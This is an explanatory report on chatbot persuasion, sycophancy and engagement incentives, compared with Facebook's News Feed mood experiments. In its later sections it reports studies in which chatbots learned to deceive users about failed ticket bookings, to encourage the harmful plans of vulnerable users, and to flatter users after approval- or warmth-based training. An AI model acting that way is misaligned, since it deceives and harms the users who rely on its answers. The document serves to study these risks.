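# Chatbot persuasion and emotional influence: the evidence, and how it compares with the News Feed experiments

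## What it means for a chatbot to influence someone

A chatbot is an AI system that converses in natural language. The word covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for tasks from homework to tax questions, and companion chatbots, which companies design or sell to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives and companion apps had tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts. People ask chatbots for advice, argue with them and sometimes confide in them, and researchers have begun to measure how much these conversations change users.

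### Beliefs, feelings and behaviour

A conversation with a chatbot may change what a person believes, feels or does. Beliefs concern how things are (did a secret group stage this event?), and attitudes concern how things ought to be (should the government pay everyone a basic income?). Experimenters usually treat the two alike because they measure both with ratings on a scale. Feelings include moods that last an afternoon, loneliness that grows or eases over months, and attachment to the chatbot itself. Behaviour includes votes, purchases, donations and the number of hours someone spends using the chatbot.

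Evidence about one kind of influence does not carry over to the others. Someone can come to support a policy without acting on it, or feel better after a chat that changed none of their opinions. The methods also differ. A rating takes seconds to collect, whereas studying loneliness takes weeks of observation. To study behaviour, researchers have to give people something to do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave participants the chance to sign a petition and give away a bonus. Mood can show in what people write, which Facebook's researchers examined in their 2012 News Feed experiment.

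### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes, feels or does. Some writers reserve the word for honest argument, and others extend it to threats. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) excludes coercion and exploitation, and uses the word to cover rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence, while manipulation deceives people or bypasses their reasoning.

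Suppose a user with savings and a credit card debt of about the same size asks a chatbot whether to pay off the debt. A rationally persuasive reply might be: "Your card charges 22 percent and your savings pay 4, so each £1,000 you leave in the account costs you about £180 a year. I'd keep enough back for an emergency and use the rest to pay down the card. The answer changes if the card is on a 0 percent offer, so it's worth checking your statement first." A manipulative reply might be: "After what you told me about your father's debts, I'd hate to watch you turn into him. Anyone who really loved their kids would do this tonight."

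The user can check each step of the first reply and reject it. The second relies on guilt, a false deadline and something the user confided earlier, and gives no reason to repay a debt. Yet both replies give the same advice, and it is probably good. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. Honest argument can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who takes sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

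Philosophers have not found an exact line between manipulation and other kinds of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and each leaves something out. If manipulation has to be hidden from its target, guilt trips and nagging do not qualify, since the target can usually see what is going on. If every appeal to feeling counts, so do graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative. The trickery account covers an invented deadline but not peer pressure. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds testimony as a difficult case, because people accept much of what a credible source tells them without consciously reasoning about it, and this is unlikely to be manipulation. Much of what users learn from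 chatbots reaches them this way.

In practice, the two kinds also occur together. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client's body in the same pitch. With chatbots, the hardest cases involve information. A reply full of statistics looks like rational persuasion, but it is deception if the statistics are false, and philosophers disagree about what to call it if they are true but all favour one side. A participant's rating may move by the same amount in every case, so a ten-point shift is evidence of persuasion in the broad sense, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out how much of it was manipulation.

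Persuasion can also be overt or covert. In overt persuasion the chatbot argues a side openly, while in covert persuasion it works arguments into conversations about other things without saying so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using the topic of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They instructed the covert chatbot to mention the policy in passing when the conversation turned to subjects such as financial stability or social welfare, at most once per session, and to argue against the position the user had given beforehand. The overt chatbot also argued against the user's position, but in a conversation about basic income itself.

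A chatbot can hide its intent and still give good reasons, or be open about its intent and still use guilt. Some philosophers hold that hidden intent is enough to make influence manipulative, in which case a covert chatbot is manipulative even when its reasons are good. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) builds this into its taxonomy by contrasting a stated intent, such as to help or inform, with a hidden one, such as to sell the user something more expensive or keep the user from leaving.

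### How researchers measure an effect

Most studies of belief ask people to rate their belief on a numerical scale before and after a conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people rate their confidence, from 0 to 100, in a conspiracy theory or some other claim that experts reject. A chatbot then argued against the claim with facts for two rounds. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points.

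A before-and-after gap like this may not be entirely due to the rebuttal, because people's answers vary from one asking to the next. Boissin and colleagues kept only people who started at 50 or above, so these participants' answers were likely to fall somewhat even without a rebuttal. Every participant got the rebuttal (the experiment varied who seemed to be delivering it), so the study cannot show what would have happened without one. Finding out requires a control group of people who go through the same procedure but have no persuasive conversation, with participants assigned to groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference afterwards reflects either the conversation or luck, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference luck would produce.

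In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) define a persuasive effect as the average opinion in the treated group after the conversation minus the average in the control group. In their experiments, the effect was typically around 10 points out of 100. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares that to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

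Scales differ between studies, so researchers often convert points into standard deviations (SDs). The SD describes how widely people's answers spread around their average, and the SD effect is the difference between the groups divided by that spread. The overt conversation in the basic income study moved answers by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The published figures imply an SD of about 1.4 points, so the sum is:

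0.49 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.35

More precisely, Velez and colleagues report 0.36 SD. If the answers followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above roughly 64 percent of those who had no such conversation. The 0.49-point shift is about 12 percent of the four-point distance between 1 and 5. That equals about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100, close to the typical result of Hackenburg and colleagues.

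The conversion depends on who is in the sample, because the SD does. A 10-point shift equals 0.5 SD if answers have an SD of 20 points, but only 0.33 SD if they have an SD of 30 points. The same shift is therefore a larger effect in SDs for a group whose members largely agree at the start.

Points on a scale are also easy to confuse with percentages of people. When Velez and colleagues recast one of their questions as a hypothetical ballot, counting neutral answers as votes against, the overt conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. That figure is the share of people who changed sides, many of whom may have moved only slightly on the scale. The figure of 12 points is how far the average person moved.

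Treatments do not always reach the people assigned to them. Over eight weeks, only 60 percent of the users whom Velez and colleagues assigned to the covert chatbot had even one conversation in which basic income came up. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, counting those whom it never reached, and here it was 0.034 SD. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, the researchers divided this figure by the amount that assignment had raised the chance of receiving it, which was 51 percentage points:

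0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

Their own figure, from unrounded data, is 0.068. The division is valid only if the covert instruction had no effect on users who never saw the argument, and if no user would have seen it outside the covert group but not in it. For a question about a whole population, the intent-to-treat effect is usually more useful because it already accounts for how often people receive the message.

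### How a chatbot is made, and who can steer it

Developers build the model behind a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other material. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves towards users by training it on examples of good replies and using reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. The company that runs the product adds a chat interface, often web search, and a system prompt, which is a set of hidden standing instructions. The plainest instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models was "Be as persuasive as you can". Many products also have a memory of past conversations, which allows personalisation, meaning that the system adapts its replies to the information it has about a user. Velez and colleagues imitated this by asking participants who already used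 AI to bring a handoff document from their usual assistant.

The developer has the most control, since it decides the training and the system prompt and can reach every user at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite this as an example of what steering could look like, though it was too blatant to go unnoticed. A chatbot that only favoured some sources over others would be much harder to catch. Businesses that build a product on another company's model can also write their own instructions.

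According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in chats or to deploy AI sales agents on their websites. A political campaign or a foreign government can run its own chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that special training could turn even small open models, many of which run on a laptop, into effective persuaders. Campaigns can also try to influence the web pages that other companies' chatbots retrieve. Criminals use AI-generated messages to persuade people to hand over money or sensitive information. Some users ask to be influenced, signing up for weight-loss or study coaching because they want a push.

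A chatbot may also influence someone without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products optimised for user engagement fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. It also warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. Definitions of persuasion that require an intentional persuader do not easily cover such cases. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define persuasive and manipulative outputs by how they are likely to work on the user, so their definition applies whether or not anyone at the company intended the influence.

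### From one conversation to a population

The central question is whether an effect seen in one conversation becomes an effect on a population. The average change across all users is roughly the share who have a persuasive conversation multiplied by the average change among them. If one user in a hundred has a conversation that moves them 12 points, the average change across all users is 0.12 points.

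There are good reasons to expect the share to be small. Simon argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Few users raise any given political topic, and a chatbot that keeps raising it unprompted may put them off. The effect on those reached could also be smaller outside the laboratory, where people hear competing views and face worse consequences for being wrong.

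On the other hand, a chatbot's influence could matter more in ordinary use than in experiments. Participants in most experiments use an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas ordinary users return to one they know, which may remember them and could repeat a message for months. A company that changed its chatbot's system prompt would also push all its users in the same direction, so even a very small average shift could matter in a close election.

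Much of the disagreement comes from how studies are designed. In a survey experiment, researchers assign paid participants a message or conversation and question them before or after it. Nearly everyone receives the treatment, so the result measures the effect of a conversation that takes place. A field experiment randomises people while they use a product for their own purposes, and its result also reflects how often the persuasion happens at all. Effects in field experiments are hard to detect. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their covert chatbot's effect still ran from zero to 0.069 standard deviations.

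## What the News Feed experiments did and found

For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from 689,003 users, without telling them, to find out whether the tone of their own posts would change. The tone changed very slightly. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) took this as evidence of emotional contagion, the spread of a mood from one person to another through what people express. Researchers still argue about the paper, and later experiments have measured mood and political views more directly.

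### How the experiment worked

The News Feed is the list of posts people see when they open Facebook. Friends post far more than anyone can read, so an algorithm chooses what to show. In 2013 it chose from about 1,500 items at any one time, according to a Facebook figure cited in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* (Meyer, 2014).

Kramer and colleagues changed this choice for some users. Their software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. One group of users then saw fewer positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. A hidden post could appear the next time the feed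 loaded, and it always stayed on the friend's own page.

Losing posts might change what people write regardless of the posts' tone, so each experimental group had a control group that lost a similar share of all posts at random. The two control groups lost different shares because 46.8 percent of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4 percent contained a negative one. The right comparison for a user who lost 10 percent of positive posts was someone who lost 4.68 percent of all posts, while for a user who lost 10 percent of negative posts it was someone who lost 2.24 percent.

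The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in users' own status updates. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once during the week. Together, the groups wrote over 3 million posts with over 122 million words. The table compares each group with its control group, and d is the same measure as the SD effect.

| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written |
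|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) | 96.7% of control |
| Negative | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) | 99.7% of control |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every 10,000 words they wrote. The average post was about 40 words long, so they used about one fewer positive word in every 25 posts.

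Both groups also wrote less overall. Facebook had run the test partly to learn whether emotional posts are more engaging, and Meyer pointed out that it now knew it could get people to write more by showing them emotional posts.

### What an effect this small means

The smallest effect in the paper, d = 0.001, is probably a misprint. When two groups are the same size, d is roughly twice the test statistic, t, divided by the square root of the total number of people. For this result t was 2.71, and there were about 310,000 people in the comparison:

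2 × 2.71 ÷ √310,000 ≈ 0.01

The same calculation reproduces the other three values of d, so the true figure is probably ten times the printed one. This makes little practical difference, because even an effect of 0.02 SD would only move a person from the middle of the group to above 50.8 percent of it.

With so many participants, differences too small to matter can still be statistically significant, as Pew Research Center's *Facebook's experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) explained. Kramer himself wrote that the impact was the smallest that could be detected statistically.

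Kramer and colleagues gave two reasons for taking the effects seriously. First, the treatment was mild, and mood is hard to shift given everything else that happens to people in a week. This is reasonable, and a stronger treatment might well have had a larger effect. Second, Facebook was so large that, by their estimate, even an effect of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

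The published averages don't show whether that total came from hundreds of thousands of people who each wrote one stray word and felt no different, or partly from a few people who felt much worse.

### Whether the words show what people felt

The researchers inferred users' emotions from word counts, a crude measure for short posts, instead of asking users how they felt. Meyer quotes John Grohol, founder of the website Psych Central, who pointed out that the word-counting software would find both positive and negative emotion in "I am not happy". Kramer and colleagues had already noted that scores from this software correlate with people's own reports of well-being and with physiological measures. Such errors should also affect the treated and control groups about equally, in which case they would hide a real difference more often than create a false one.

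A more serious problem is that people may adjust their tone to suit what their friends are posting. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. Kramer and colleagues argued that mimicry alone could not explain their results, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words, even though they had not seen more of them. But tact could explain this too, since a person who sees fewer negative posts may feel freer to share good news without being any happier.

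In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used data from millions of Facebook users to show that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining. This supports the idea that emotional expression spreads between friends, but this study, too, measured words, so it does not settle whether moods spread as well.

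### The argument over consent

Kramer and colleagues wrote that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that users had given informed consent by agreeing to it when they opened their accounts. They also noted that software did the counting, so no researcher read anyone's posts. But the policy in force in January 2012 did not include the word "research". Facebook added it that May, according to a Forbes report that Meyer cites. Kramer and colleagues also did not mention telling users afterwards, although the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain any deception to participants.

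No ethics board reviewed the experiment before it ran. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board did not need to review the study because Hancock had worked only with the results, after Facebook had collected the data. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for the journal PNAS, told The Atlantic that she had been concerned until the authors said their local board had approved it, apparently because Facebook alters people's feeds all the time. She said she was still "a little creeped out".

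The best defence of the experiment is that Facebook alters feeds anyway. Its algorithm hides most posts, and there is no neutral version of the feed that researchers could have left alone. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, objected that Facebook has to label its advertisements, but in this experiment it tried to find out whether it could make people feel bad without their noticing. Kramer replied that the goal was never to upset anyone. He apologised for the way the paper had described the research, and said that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety it caused.

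In July 2014 PNAS published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about the study. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, stood by the decision to publish it. The journal follows US federal rules under which researchers should usually obtain informed consent and let people opt out, but Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow them. Verma still called it a matter of concern that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and opting out.

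The criticism may have helped bring about an ethical review process at Facebook, according to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. Some observers believe that companies still run such experiments but no longer publish them, possibly because of the criticism.

### Later experiments on mood

Researchers have since asked people directly how they feel, usually after paying them to stay off a platform. The largest such trial, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered 27 percent of them $150 to deactivate for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that everyone would feel part of a deactivation study. At the end, participants rated how often they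 had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 SD. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. On average, the gains were equivalent to about 4 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", and were about a fifth of what a typical psychological treatment achieves. The effect of leaving Instagram appeared larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

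Other trials also suggest that deactivating an account improves well-being. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of Facebook users during the 2022 French presidential election, combined its own result with earlier ones and estimated the average gain at 0.05 standard deviations.

The trials mostly compare using one platform with using whatever replaces it, so these figures don't show the effect of giving up social media. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs that way. Participants also knew that they had left, and may have expected to feel better. They were not typical users either, since fewer than 1 percent of the people whom Allcott and colleagues invited completed the study. Asking for consent can make a sample less representative in this way, a problem Kramer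 and colleagues avoided because they enrolled users without asking.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, came closer to the original question because the researchers changed the content of feeds and asked participants about their emotions. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 people install a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

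Surveys placed among the posts asked people to rate how they felt at that moment from 0 to 100. Anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by almost 4 among those who saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts among those who saw more. Calm and excitement did not change. When Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants after the experiment about their emotions on social media over the past week, they detected no effect. Feeds can therefore change how people feel while scrolling, but this study found no evidence that the feeling lasts. It also did not test specifically for contagion, because a hostile post may make people angry through its political content, regardless of its author's mood.

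### Votes and political views

A reminder on Facebook can get more people to vote. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Bond and colleagues tested one on about 61 million users. Most saw a version with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. The researchers matched about 6 million users to public voting records and estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 additional voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again detected an increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017), even though such reminders usually have less effect when campaigns are already contacting many voters.

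The message directly affected well under 1 percent of the people who saw it. The evidence is still unusually good, because official records show who voted, so researchers did not have to rely on what people said. But a reminder only needs to get people to act on a preference they already have, which is easier than changing the preference.

In 2020, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let academics alter the feeds of consenting users for three months around the presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. They published the first results in 2023, and none of the three feed changes below had a detectable effect on political attitudes:

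- **Chronological feeds.** Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, showed some users the newest posts first instead of letting the algorithm choose. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content.
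- **No reshared posts.** In another experiment by Guess and colleagues with about 23,000 Facebook users, some saw no posts that others had reshared. They ended up knowing less about the news, because more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).
- **Fewer like-minded sources.** Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from friends, pages and groups with the user's own politics from 54 percent to 36 percent.

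These results are evidence against the idea that feeds quickly make people more partisan, but they do not exclude small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could only rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Posts about politics or social issues also made up only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, so even a large change to the feed may have altered little of what people read about politics.

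Experiments that targeted political content have had more success. Much of this work concerns affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party about 2 degrees warmer on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", while those who saw more of them rated it about 2.5 degrees colder.

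*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, which tested five alternative rankings over six months with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, including one that favoured posts both Republicans and Democrats would value. Averaged over all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, a change too small for the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues to have detected. Well-being did not change. The browser extension that re-ranked the feeds only worked on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. However, polarisation was one of ten main outcomes and the effect was small, so the result could partly be luck.

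Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policies and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched became more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Affective polarisation, party loyalty and well-being did not change detectably.

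Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed and kept seeing in the chronological feed. If so, the chronological feeds that Guess and colleagues tested in 2020 may have come too late to reverse the algorithm's effects. Deactivation, by contrast, cuts people off from the accounts they follow, and it has sometimes had political effects. In a 2018 Facebook trial, it reduced polarisation.

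However, only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have been more open to new political content than people who had stayed with the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

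## Why training and business incentives could produce influence nobody ordered

Someone at Facebook decided to hide emotional posts in 2012, but a chatbot can come to flatter its users, befriend them or keep them talking without anyone deciding that it should. Developers train chatbots partly on what people approve of, and many companies earn more when users come back. These incentives can favour behaviour that nobody at the company would have asked for, if it wins approval or brings users back.

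### Training on approval

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the steps:

1. Developers train the model on examples of good replies.
2. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters do this for a large number of prompts.
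3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, called the reward.
4. They tune the chatbot to write replies with high rewards, and penalise it for straying too far from the model they started with.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable for replies like those it learned from. A number called beta sets its strength. If the tuning works perfectly, the chance of each reply follows a simple rule:

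new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ beta)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 100 percent. A large beta keeps the chatbot close to the original model, while a small one lets training move it further away to increase reward.

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the original model is equally likely to praise it or to point out the flaw. Praise earns a reward 1 higher, and beta is 0.5. Praise then gets exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4 times the weight of criticism:

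7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 1) ≈ 0.88

The chatbot now praises the plan 88 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. In the standard model of raters' choices, a reward gap of 1 means that raters preferred the praise in about 73 percent of comparisons. They preferred to hear about the flaw in the other 27 percent or so, but the tuned chatbot mentions it only 12 percent of the time. Halving beta to 0.25 would raise the praise rate to 98 percent.

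The effect also depends on how often the original model praised the plan. If it had done so only 1 percent of the time, the same training would have raised that to about 7 percent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia therefore expect little change on questions where the model is confident of the answer whatever the user believes (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026).

### Why the reward might favour agreement

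Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. RLHF increases it only if the reward already favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why the reward might do so. A rater may choose the reply that seems more supportive, even knowing that the user is wrong, or may share the user's mistake. The researchers expect the second problem to be worse when people rate replies to their own questions, but they have not tested this.

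The researchers tested how often reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a false belief to factual questions, for example with the words "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

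Next, a chatbot wrote several replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Optimising for approval can therefore also make a chatbot more accurate, depending on what the reward favours. In this test, a chatbot was still more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before. Commercial developers use their own reward models, but these may favour agreement less.

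### Why approval and benefit come apart

People usually rate a reply straight after reading it, when they know whether they liked it but not whether it helped. Someone whose weak business plan is praised may rate the reply highly and lose money on the plan a year later. Users also can't see some mistakes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked it to book tickets, but its booking tool was faulty. The users could not see the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

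In another of their settings, simulated users talked about problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 percent of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide this. However, the researchers built both the users' susceptibility and the hints about it into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would reward such replies.

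Real users do sometimes rate risky conversations more highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes Claude, used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, these conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words and often regretted it. This fits the idea that people mark down harm only when they notice it. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

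Meta has trained a chatbot on the approval of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. The researchers combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on the public. The version whose training gave the most weight to hearts received 28 percent more of them, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its tone also became bubblier, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent.

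It also said "bye" about four times as often as the ordinary version and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly chat, so the chatbot learned to end chats. Training on approval had made it more affectionate and, if anything, worse at keeping people talking. Training on a different signal, such as how long users stay, is more likely to produce a chatbot that prolongs conversations.

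### Training for warmth

Many developers now train chatbots to sound warm and friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this changes more than the tone. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in warmer language while preserving the meaning and the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

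The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

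When the user mentioned feeling sad, the average gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The gap also grew, to 11 points, when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It reached 12.1 points when a message contained both a false belief and an emotion. A chatbot trained for warmth may therefore be least reliable with users who are unhappy and mistaken, and such users may be especially likely to want a warm reply.

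Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining by itself does not explain the damage. Using a system prompt to ask a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably not have noticed the problem.

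One weakness is that the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, and such language is already close to agreement. This could explain part of the rise in sycophancy, but it less obviously explains the extra errors on questions where the user had expressed no opinion. Companies may also train their models more carefully than the researchers did. Finally, the tests measured the chatbots' answers, not their effect on people. Measuring that effect takes experiments such as the month-long trial of relationship-seeking models, whose replies invite a personal bond.

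### Return visits, subscriptions and advertising

A company can also optimise directly for the time people spend with a chatbot. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, did this. In one version, Chai trained a reward model on past chats to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The approach made conversations up to 70 percent longer and raised the number of users who came back by more than 30 percent.

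This was engagement-maximising design, which aims to increase how long or how often people use a product. Chai chose the goal but didn't specify how replies should achieve it. The reward model would score a reply highly if it kept people talking, whether it was funny or made them feel guilty about leaving.

Companies can create a similar pull without training on engagement, through their choice of which version to release. When Han and colleagues applied their reward model to ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's scores closely matched the changes in how many hearts each version had received. They proposed using the reward model to block versions that users would like less. If a company repeatedly drops the versions that lose users, its chatbot may drift towards flattery even though each decision looks like ordinary quality control.

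The business model affects how strong these incentives are and what they encourage. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee brings in no extra money by chatting longer, and every reply adds to the company's computing costs. The company needs the subscriber to renew, which gives it a reason to make the chatbot useful but also hard to give up. With advertising, longer conversations can pay for themselves because they leave room for more ads.

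ChatGPT now has both kinds of income. Less than 200 days after they launched, ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that the chatbot reached 1.2 billion people a week by October 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers can pay per view or per click, and that the system picks ads partly by the context and intent of the conversation.

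On its page about testing ads in ChatGPT (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not change the chatbot's answers. Even if it keeps that promise, it earns more when people spend longer in conversations, especially about things they might buy. This gives OpenAI an incentive to encourage such conversations, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to increase ad revenue.

### What pushes the other way

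Users can leave a chatbot that annoys or misleads them. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave a larger share of thumbs-down on their first day were less likely to be active in their second week. Each additional 10 percentage points went with 7 percent lower odds of being active. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a company cannot ignore bad replies for long. The risk of losing users does less to discourage flattery, since the flattered users may be the most satisfied customers.

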